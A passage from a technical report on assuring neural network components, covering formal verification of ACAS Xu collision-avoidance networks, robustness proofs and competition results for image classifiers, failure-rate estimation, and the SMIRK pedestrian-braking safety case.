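| active | active | 1 to 3 | (x − 1) + (3 − x) = 2 | No |
| active | inactive | 3 to 4 | x − 1, which is 2 to 3 | No |
| inactive | active | 0 to 1 | 3 − x, which is 2 to 3 | No |
| inactive | inactive | None, since x cannot be below 1 and above 3 | | No |

None of the combinations contains a violation, so the property holds for all infinitely many values of x. If the score for turning were 2.5 instead, the first row would give a counterexample at x = 2, where clear of conflict would have the lower score, 2, and would be chosen.

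A network with 300 ReLU neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 10⁹⁰, so no solver can check them all. Reluplex, an algorithm by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, without enforcing the ReLU rule. It then repairs the neurons that violate the rule, and splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times.

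It also calculates bounds that can settle a neuron without a split. If x in the example lay between 1.5 and 2.5, both totals would be at least 0.5, so both neurons would be active and only the first row would remain. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. Property 3 needed about 1,240 splits per network and took 11 minutes on average, while some other proofs took more than a day.

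Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledge that the proofs are therefore not guaranteed to be correct. Faster tools have since appeared, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ten properties, with a time limit of 116 seconds for each check.

### What property 3 contributes to a safety case

Property 3 is a component-level, open-loop property. In an assurance case, its proof supports the claim that the network advises a turn whenever a fast intruder is close, ahead and approaching. A short calculation shows that the proof gives little support to the larger claim that the ownship avoids such intruders.

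At the speeds in property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, and that counts as a near mid-air collision. If they stay vertically separated for another five seconds, they will be more than a mile apart by the time they reach the same altitude, so neither needs to turn.

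The proof of property 3 is still a useful check that the network has learned a sensible pattern in one region of its inputs. If every input can take any value in its range, that region contains about one forty-millionth of the possible inputs.

### Collisions when the networks steer

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyse the closed-loop system to see whether aircraft collide when the ownship follows the networks' advice. They assume, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, that the ownship obeys every advisory at once and turns at exactly the advised rate, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, and the networks issue a new advisory every second. Bak and Tran check once a second for a collision, which they define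 as a horizontal distance below 500 feet at the same altitude.

A proof of safety under favourable assumptions is less valuable because real flights will violate them, but a counterexample under the same assumptions is more valuable because a noisy sensor or a slow response can't have caused the collision.

Simulating every possible encounter forwards is impossible, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

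1. They divided all possible collision states into small boxes. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this gave 1,267,200 boxes.
2. For each box and each advisory, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following that advisory.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on each grid point, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given that advisory.
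4. They repeated the last two steps. If no earlier states remained, no encounter could end in that box. If they reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, they had found a complete path to a collision.

The rounding replaces infinitely many states with a finite number, so a computer can run the network on each one without anyone having to analyze its neurons. But the rounded system differs slightly from the original, so a collision in one may not happen in the other. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path with the original networks. If no collision occurred, they halved the rounding steps and searched again.

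The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision between aircraft when the original networks were in use. In one encounter, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way.

In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, is already clear of its path. Given the starting positions and speeds, the intruder would pass about 4,300 feet away if the ownship flew straight. But the networks advise a right turn, and about a minute later the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

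A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and θ jumps from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

They then proved that the rounded system, with rounding steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, never leads to a collision if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They also proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at exactly 185. When they allowed ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a case at 964 feet per second in which the original networks lead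 to a collision.

The first of these safe ranges starts at about 590 knots, so it barely overlaps with the speeds below 600 knots that the standards allow. Both proofs also concern the rounded system. If engineers installed the rounding step in the aircraft, the proofs would apply to the software it runs. Otherwise, a substitution step has to connect the rounded system to the original, and small differences in position can change an advisory.

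The counterexamples are defeaters that refute the claim that the networks prevent collisions throughout their operating range. They give little information about how often collisions would happen. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, which averaged 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft were at the same altitude. These encounters were spread evenly over the possible speeds and angles, so the figure is not an error rate for real air traffic. The simulations also missed the more extreme cases. In 150 million runs at equal altitude, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

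### Why the proved properties did not prevent the collisions

The encounter in which the intruder approaches from behind does not meet the conditions of any of the ten properties. The ownship is too slow for the first four, the intruder is too fast for property 5 and on the wrong heading for property 6, and the last four apply to networks for other values of τ. Every network could therefore satisfy all ten properties without preventing this collision.

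More properties of the same kind might cover some of the missing cases, but whether an advisory is safe depends on where it takes the aircraft and what the networks will advise there. An advisory that seems reasonable by itself can put the aircraft where the next advisory is harmful. Property 3 allows a left turn one second and a right turn the next, which would leave the ownship on roughly its original course.

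An open-loop property can nevertheless be enough for closed-loop safety if engineers choose it with the motion in mind.

### Deriving the specification from a proof about the whole system

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with the system before addressing the network. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. Engineers use it to describe the physics and a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are permitted in each state without choosing among them. They then prove that a controller that always stays within the envelope is safe for an unlimited time.

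The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every permitted action. The network's specification follows from it:

for every state s: if s satisfies the invariant, then the envelope permits the action that the network chooses in s.

This is an open-loop property with a precondition and a postcondition. If the network satisfies it, the system stays safe at every step. The first state satisfies the invariant, so the network selects a permitted action, which leads to another state that satisfies the invariant, and so on.

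The braking planner from earlier in the report illustrates this. Suppose the vehicle can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and the planner decides every half second. The invariant is that the vehicle can still stop in time, so d ≥ v²/16. At 10 metres per second, it needs 6.25 metres. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, the planner may keep its speed, because half a second later it will still have 15 metres. If the obstacle is 10 metres away, keeping the speed would leave only 5 metres, so that action is outside the envelope, but full braking is still permitted.

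Specifications of this kind contain terms such as v², which most verification tools cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, pass the resulting linear problems to an existing tool, and check any apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For their aircraft example, a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion problems, while their method produced about 19,000.

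VCAS is a related set of networks that advises an aircraft to climb or descend instead of turning. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of these networks against a safety envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved for vertical collision avoidance. They tested one network for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", with intruders in level flight. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" satisfied the specification. The other six failed, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs for each. In one example, the network advises a descent after a previous advisory to climb, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

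The two successful proofs cover only intruders in level flight. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. Teuber and colleagues also left out clear-of-conflict advisories, following earlier work. The proofs therefore support the claim that no instruction to climb or descend leads to a collision with a level intruder, but either network might still wrongly advise that no action is needed.

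The York guidance requires an assurance case to support the claim that a machine-learning model's requirements are the right ones. This approach supports a large part of that claim with a proof, which the ten properties lack, that the requirement on the network is sufficient for safety in the modelled system. The assurance case must still show that the modelled system resembles real flight, including its assumptions about the sensors, the ownship's response and the intruder. Flight tests and radar data can provide evidence about those assumptions.

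One could also try to extract a specification from the trained network. *Prophecy* (2025) does this for an ACAS Xu network by finding conditions on its neuron values that lead to each advisory. These conditions can help engineers understand the network, but they describe what it does, and a safety case requires a specification of what it should do.

### Reproducing the lookup table exactly

Neural versions of ACAS Xu were still research prototypes in 2026. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, worked on two simplified open-source versions, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They used the lookup table as the specification, so the software must give the same advisory as the table at every point on the table's grid.

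No network that Christensen and colleagues trained gave the correct advisory at every grid point, so they added a second, smaller table. After training, they ran each network on all of these points and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In use, the software checks this table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry for the situation. The researchers call the combination a safety net.

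The networks for turns gave the right advisory at 99.65% of the grid points on average, leaving roughly 7,500 exceptions among 2.15 million. With the exceptions included, the system takes less than 5 megabytes. The networks for climbs and descents were right at 97.77% of the points, and that system takes about 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for exceptions. Both would fit on a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

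The grid is finite, so running the software on every point is a complete check. The network was also trained on every grid point, so the usual concern that a network may fail on inputs absent from its training does not arise on the grid. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several objectives in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's draft guidance, including the one that requires limits on how much worse a model performs on new data.

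However, an aircraft is rarely exactly on a grid point. The safety net rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates between neighbouring points, so the two may give different advice. The grid has only 41 values for each angle, or one every 9 degrees on average. A team that built an earlier safety net in 2021 avoided this problem by proving that the safety net agreed with the table over continuous boxes of inputs, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and one fixed pair of speeds.

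The system is also considerably simplified. In the version for turns, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The grid has about 54,000 points for each network, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion. They present their system as a demonstration of the method.

This result would support the step in an assurance case where the neural network replaces the table. If engineers already have a safety case for the table, agreement at every grid point lets them transfer much of it to the network. They still need separate evidence that the table is safe, which they can't assume. Teuber and colleagues note that Jeannin and colleagues had shown the original proposal for ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, to be unsafe.

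## Image classifiers and robustness to small changes in the picture

The engineers who wrote the ACAS Xu properties could set limits on distances, angles and speeds. An image classifier, a network that assigns a picture to one of several classes, receives only pixel values, and nobody can define a stop sign as a set of limits on those. Researchers have therefore mostly proved local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer. This property, which the TIGARS team called pointwise robustness, does not require a definition of a stop sign.

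### A formula about one picture

To state the property, an engineer needs an image x, a measure of the distance between images, and a radius ε. The usual measure is the largest change in any single pixel value. Let F_j(x) be the network's score for class j, and let c be the class with the highest score for x. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, give the property in a form equivalent to this one:

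for every image x′: if no pixel value in x′ differs from the same value in x by more than ε, then F_c(x′) > F_j(x′) for every other class j.

Robustness to small changes in the picture is a component-level, open-loop property. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1. At a radius of 1/255, each value may go up or down by one step, or stay the same, and nobody would notice the change. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures lie within that radius, a number with almost 1,500 digits.

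The class c is the one the network assigns to x, whether or not it is correct. If the network misclassifies a stop sign as a give-way sign, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same error for every slightly changed version of the picture. An assurance case can therefore use such a proof only if someone has also checked that c is the correct class for x.

### A proof by bound propagation

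Suppose a picture has two pixels, with brightness a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, and the network has a single layer that computes two scores:

stop = 2a + b and give way = a + 2b.

The network scores this picture 1.5 for "stop" and 1.2 for "give way", so it answers "stop". To prove robustness at a radius of 0.04, a tool replaces each pixel value with a range, 0.56 to 0.64 for a and 0.26 to 0.34 for b. The lowest possible score for "stop" is 2 × 0.56 + 0.26 = 1.38. The highest possible score for "give way" is 0.64 + 2 × 0.34 = 1.32. Because 1.38 is greater than 1.32, no change within the radius can alter the answer.

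At a radius of 0.1, the same calculation gives a lowest score of 1.2 for "stop" and a highest score of 1.5 for "give way", which neither proves robustness nor provides a counterexample. "Stop" gets its lowest score when both pixels are dark and "give way" gets its highest when both are bright, which cannot happen in the same picture. If the tool subtracts one score from the other before inserting the ranges, it gets a − b, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the answer is still "stop". The network is robust at any radius below 0.15, but the separate ranges prove this only below 0.05.

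In a deeper network, the tool passes the ranges from layer to layer. For example, a ReLU neuron turns a range of −0.2 to 0.5 into 0 to 0.5. Each layer can add slack, as in the two-pixel example, and after many layers the ranges may be too wide to prove anything.

### What tools could prove in 2025

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verification tools, gives every entrant the same networks, specifications and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools on 25 benchmarks. A seventh edition followed in 2026.

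α,β-CROWN won in 2025. It bounds each neuron with linear formulas instead of plain ranges, which preserves relations such as a − b. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, as Reluplex does. The table shows its results on six sets of image classifiers. An instance consists of one network, one specification and one time limit.

| Pictures | Parameters in the network | Values in each picture | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
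|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
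| ImageNet, with the network VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

These counts do not measure how often a network is robust, because the CIFAR and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out the instances that a simple method could prove, to make the competition harder. The CIFAR-10 benchmark also leaves out pictures for which an ordinary search found a counterexample.

The traffic-sign result is the closest to driving and also the worst. Three networks, which classified between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly, were each tested on three pictures at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The tool found counterexamples in 43 of the 45 instances, including at least seven of the nine at the smallest radius. The networks are unusual because most of their weights are restricted to −1 and 1 to save computing power, so the result may not carry over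 to ordinary networks.

Bloomfield and colleagues suspected that such fragility is intrinsic to classifiers, not a fault engineers can fix. The CIFAR-10 networks are some evidence against this. Their developers trained them on deliberately altered pictures, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 125 of 200 selected instances at a radius of 1/255. But these networks misclassify about 40% of unaltered test pictures, so they would be of little use in a vehicle.

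The MetaRoom specifications describe a movement of the camera instead of arbitrary noise, which gives them a clearer physical meaning. Each pixel may take any value within the range it covers while the camera moves. The movements are tiny, such as 0.00025 degrees or a hundredth of a millimetre, which a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers in a microsecond.

Most of the networks are also smaller or simpler than those engineers would want to install. The CIFAR-10 networks are vision transformers, a common modern design, but their developers greatly reduced the number of layers to make proofs feasible. Another benchmark replaces the main part of the object detector YOLO with a much smaller network and uses pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels. The high-definition frame in the stop-sign example has about 2,000 times as many values as a CIFAR picture, before any resizing. VGG-16 is an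 exception because it is large, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its instances, but some of those allow only a single pixel to change.

A result that the competition counts as proved may also be wrong. The organisers scored the tools twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it violated the specification with no numerical tolerance when they replayed it. They then allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because rounding differs between computers. Under the strict rule, the tool NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 instances counted as proved. With the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of those as wrong, and NNV's score for the benchmark fell to zero. Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may partly explain the wrong results.

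Another benchmark contained 50 instances with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was false. The tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported 12 and 18 proofs respectively. A year earlier, the tool Marabou was unreliable on vision transformers because an optimiser it relied on could wrongly report that no counterexample existed (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). An assurance case that cites a robustness proof therefore also needs a claim that the tool is sound. The competition organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

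### Objections that better tools would not answer

Bloomfield and colleagues criticised the property itself as well as the tools. Their first objection was that the radius, ε, is arbitrary. No road hazard determines whether ε should be 1/255 or 8/255, whereas the minimum deceleration in the braking rule follows from physics.

Their second objection was that engineers cannot list the images a vehicle will meet, so they do not know which pictures to prove the classifier robust around. Geng and colleagues provide evidence for this from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They report that none of the test pictures fell within the regions around training pictures that tools could verify. In one example, the training picture closest to a new picture of a 1 had an altered version only 0.2 away that the network classified as an 8. The new picture was further away than that, so any region around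 the training picture large enough to include it would also have included the misclassified version.

The third objection was that pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance, although hardly anyone would notice. Other pictures at a much smaller distance can look clearly different. Bloomfield and colleagues added that an attacker doesn't need invisible changes and could just cover the stop sign.

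A more serious problem with pixel distance is that a change within the radius can alter the correct answer. Suppose fog reduces the contrast so much that every pixel value lies between 0.45 and 0.55, both in a picture of an 80 km/h sign and in a picture of a 30 km/h sign. No pixel then differs by more than 0.1 between the two pictures. If engineers prove that the network answers "80" for every picture within a radius of 0.1 around the first, they have also proved that it reads the 30 km/h sign as 80.

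The same reasoning limits how robust any classifier should be. If two pictures with different correct answers are at most 2ε apart, the picture halfway between them lies within ε of both, so no network can be correct on both and robust at radius ε around each. At a radius of 0.5 this applies to every pair of pictures, because a uniformly grey picture is within 0.5 of all of them. At 1/255 it applies only to pictures that are almost identical, so the objection mainly applies to attempts to make proofs more useful by enlarging the radius.

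### Robustness as part of a failure rate

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* argues that people accept some risk in every practical application, so engineers need to know what share of the slightly changed versions of a picture the network misclassifies more than they need to know whether it misclassifies any. It then combines those shares into an estimate of how often the classifier fails in use.

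The method divides all possible images into small cells. Each cell i has a probability p_i that the next image in use falls into it, and a failure rate λ_i, the chance that the network misclassifies an image from that cell. The overall failure rate is:

λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + p_mλ_m.

The probabilities together form the operational profile, which is the distribution D from the earlier definition of an error rate. Here is a made-up example with three cells:

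| Cell | Probability in use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (proved robust, with the correct answer) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.00058 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The total failure rate is 0.00358, or about one failure in 280 images. Cell C accounts for only 1% of use but more than 80% of the failures. Suppose C contains snow-covered signs, and in winter its probability rises to 0.10 while A's falls to 0.61. The failure rate then rises to about 0.031, more than eight times as high, although neither the network nor the evidence about its robustness has changed.

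This estimate could support the claim that the network misclassifies at most a stated share of the images it receives. That claim is more useful in an assurance case than a claim of robustness around one picture, because engineers can compare it with the error rate required for the vehicle. They can also calculate separate rates for different mistakes, which is useful because reading a red light as green is dangerous, while the reverse mostly causes delay.

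The method also gives a reason for the cell size. The researchers measured the smallest distance between recorded pictures with different labels and kept each cell's radius below half of it, so that all pictures in a cell would have the same correct label. Half the smallest distance was 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, and they chose radii of 0.3 and 0.1. However, they could measure only the pictures in the data set. Adding the two foggy signs would reduce the limit to 0.05 or less, and an unrecorded picture could reduce it further.

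As with the stop-sign error rate, the images must be independent and representative of real use. But developers usually collect similar numbers of examples for each class, even though some classes are rare on the road. The profile must also remain stable after deployment, which it does not in the winter example. The method assumes that all images within a cell are equally likely.

Formal proofs contribute less to this method than the three-cell example suggests. A proof gives a cell a failure rate of zero only if it covers the whole cell. If it covers only part, a cautious engineer has to count everything outside the proved region as a failure. For a picture with 3,072 values, a region with 90% of the cell's radius fills less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume, so the cautious failure rate is almost 100%. The CIFAR-10 cells have a radius of 0.1, but the competition's CIFAR-10 proofs used a radius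 of about 0.004. The researchers therefore estimated failure rates for their image data sets by sampling.

They also could not examine every cell, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They used a second network to compress the pictures into a few features, estimated the profile from those features, and tested a random sample of cells.

Most cells contain no recorded picture, so nobody has labelled them. In the two-dimensional experiments, where the researchers examined every cell, they had the network classify random points in each empty cell and took its most common answer as the correct label. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method counts all those answers as correct. This may help to explain why the estimated failure rates in the three experiments were below the error rates on test data: 0.49% against 1.8%,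 0.83% against 8.0%, and 0.52% against 0.79%. A reviewer would want that difference explained before accepting the estimate, because underestimating the failure rate makes a component look safer than it is.

### Specifications from the network's own neurons

Geng and colleagues respond to the problem of future images by replacing distance between pictures with similarity inside the network. A neuron-activation pattern lists some ReLU neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive. The specification for the digit 1, for example, is:

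for every image x: if x follows the pattern for 1, then the network classifies x as 1.

To find the pattern, they run the network on all training pictures of a 1 and record how often each neuron is active. With a threshold of 99%, the pattern includes the neurons that are active for at least 99% of those pictures and those that are inactive for at least 99%, and ignores the rest. An existing verification tool can then try to prove the specification, because the pattern is another set of constraints on the neurons.

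The threshold determines how many pictures the specification covers. MNIST has 10,000 test pictures:

| Threshold | Pictures that follow the pattern for their own digit | Cases of a picture following the pattern for another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer pictures follow it. Geng and colleagues report that a pattern they could verify covered up to 84% of the test pictures, while the regions around training pictures covered none. They also combined the two kinds of specification, so a proof had to cover only the pictures within the radius that also follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10, this let them prove robustness at a radius ten times as large.

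These proofs cover pictures that nobody had when the network was trained, which local robustness hardly does. But the pattern comes from the network under examination, so it has the same weakness as the conditions that Prophecy extracts from an ACAS Xu network. If the proof for the digit 1 is valid and a picture of a 7 follows the pattern, the network will misclassify that picture as a 1. Geng and colleagues show such a test picture, labelled 7, and present it as a sign that the data can be imperfect. That may be right for an untidy digit, but engineers who are trying to establish whether the network is right cannot assume that it is when it disagrees with a label.

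A runtime monitor could still use the patterns to reject any picture that does not follow the pattern for the network's answer. At the 99% threshold, it would reject about a fifth of ordinary MNIST pictures. For the pictures it accepts, the proof guarantees which answer the network gives, but engineers would have to use labelled data to estimate how often that answer is wrong.

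## Pedestrian detection for emergency braking

SMIRK is a system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Engineers specified its vision component almost entirely as error rates on labelled images. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers, a group of Swedish companies and research institutes, released the code, the images and a complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* how they applied the York guidance (AMLAS) to the system.

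The simulated car has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a version of the object detector YOLO with about 7.5 million parameters. If YOLO draws a box around a pedestrian, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. If they do not, SMIRK rejects the detection. If they do, and the detection also passes a simple plausibility check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

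The developers kept the operational design domain as small as they could. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

### From hazard to training images

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but can do almost nothing about ghost braking, which can also be fatal. The top requirement, that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, covers both hazards.

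For missed pedestrians, the chain runs as follows:

| Level | Statement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake. |
| System | SMIRK brakes if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. |
| Vision component | It identifies the pedestrian whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision. |
| Error rate | It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. |
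| Data | The images include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. |

This chain is easy to follow from top to bottom, but it includes no reason for setting the limit at 7% rather than 2%. Borg and colleagues took their required detection rate of 93% from a worked example in AMLAS, then checked in simulation that it was sufficient for SMIRK. Earlier research inspired the limit on misses. In the stop-sign example, by contrast, Paterson and colleagues started from how many missed signs would be tolerable.

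The numerical limits also don't cover the full range of distances at which the requirement on the vision component applies. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range in most of the detector's requirements. But if the pedestrian is running towards the car at 15 km/h, the two are 94 metres apart four seconds before they meet, and none of the numerical limits apply at that distance.

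The SMIRK team used the data requirements in the last row of the table in place of a definition of "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki pointed out that nobody can define a leg in pixels. Under the team's 20 requirements, the data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show people at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and each labelled box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary.

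The simulator had eight human figures: three women, three men, a boy and a male construction worker. The team scripted 616 runs for each figure, varying the speed, direction and starting point, and recorded ten images per second. The labels are exact because the simulator tracks which pixels belong to the figure. The team used a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder as objects that should not trigger braking.

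They trained the networks on two of the men and one of the women, and kept another woman, the boy and the construction worker for the final verification. This is a sensible way to test whether the detector recognises people who are not in its training images. As a result, however, the training images include no children or construction workers, although the full data set includes every type of pedestrian, as required.

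### Results on the verification images

Engineers who had not helped to develop the network tested it on 208,884 verification images. The table shows the published results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
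| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position, and the largest error was 12.8 centimetres. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement.

For repeated misses, that conclusion depends on which limit is right. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences have at most one miss, so 1% may have more, but the test allowed 3%. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss, which meets only the test's limit. A reviewer would have to ask which limit the team meant and why the other one appears.

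The rates in the first two rows also use all images as the denominator, including several thousand that show no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96% on the first requirement. Adding more images without pedestrians would lower the miss rate even if the detector did not improve.

The test counts a "false alarm" even when the detector finds a real child, if the box it draws overlaps the true one by less than half, although braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this and reserve the term "ghost braking" for the actual hazard of unnecessary braking.

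SMIRK meets the limit on false alarms only with the anomaly detector. Adding the detector cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker. He appears in about 29,000 of the images taken within 50 metres, so SMIRK missed him in about 9% of them, which exceeds the 7% limit that it meets for all pedestrians together. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most difficult group and showed that the limits hold for them, but did not draw attention to the worker.

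When SMIRK wrongly rejects a construction worker as a false detection, the specification is as much at fault as the network. It requires SMIRK to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, which contains no construction workers. The designers also adopted the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after a single wrong rejection SMIRK ignores that person for the rest of the encounter.

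### Tests of the whole system

The team also ran complete braking scenarios. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, starting point, direction and speed, so that every pair of values appeared in at least one scenario. Another 13 scenarios used the geometric shapes, and the team repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23.

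In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from the start would have slowed the car to between 3 and 4 metres per second, so the short distance alone does not explain the impact speed. The recorded delay before braking was zero, but the team measured it from the moment the radar raised the alert, so it would not include any delay in the alert itself. The vision component may have met its requirement perfectly in this test despite the collision.

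Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the simulation. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery barely changes, and it contains only objects the team put there. The detector therefore had very few chances to mistake a bush or a road sign for a person. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simpler one, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off below 10 metres.

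The SMIRK team also states that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle. They expect that the requirements would carry over to a real vehicle, while the work on data and deployment would change most. The safety case is for use in the simulator, so they did not have to defend the claim that the test images resemble a real road. That claim would probably be the hardest to defend in a safety case for a real car.

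### An exact requirement about a sample

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that engineers cannot prove a specification like the braking rule for every input to a realistic machine-learning system. They instead compare an error rate with an acceptance criterion, the lowest probability of an acceptable output that the developers will tolerate. This requirement is mathematically exact, but whether a system meets it depends on how often each input occurs, and Burton notes that nobody can fully know this for automated driving. Engineers therefore approximate the error rate by counting failures in a sample.

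SMIRK's developers chose how often each pedestrian figure appears. They compared the full data set with the pedestrians killed on Swedish roads, and raised the share of women for fairness. In the verification images, the woman, the boy and the worker each account for about a third. Near roadworks, where almost every pedestrian might be a construction worker, the same system would miss about 9% and exceed the 7% limit.

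The size of the sample determines how low a failure rate it can support. The 299 clean frames in the stop-sign example came from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a failure rate p of 1%. For any other rate, the number of independent tests without a failure is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is approximately 3/p.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
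|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

The 208,884 images come from only 1,888 scripted runs, an average of 111 images each. If the runs were independent and none contained a failure, they would support a failure rate below about 1 in 630, not the 1 in 70,000 that would follow from counting every image as an independent test. Even 1 in 630 is optimistic, because the runs share the same scenery, three human figures and two shapes.

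SMIRK's results show that misses in consecutive images are strongly dependent. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 210 pedestrians in about 152,000 images. If those misses had been independent, about 3 of the 152,395 sequences of five images would have contained two or more misses, but the testers found 201 such sequences.

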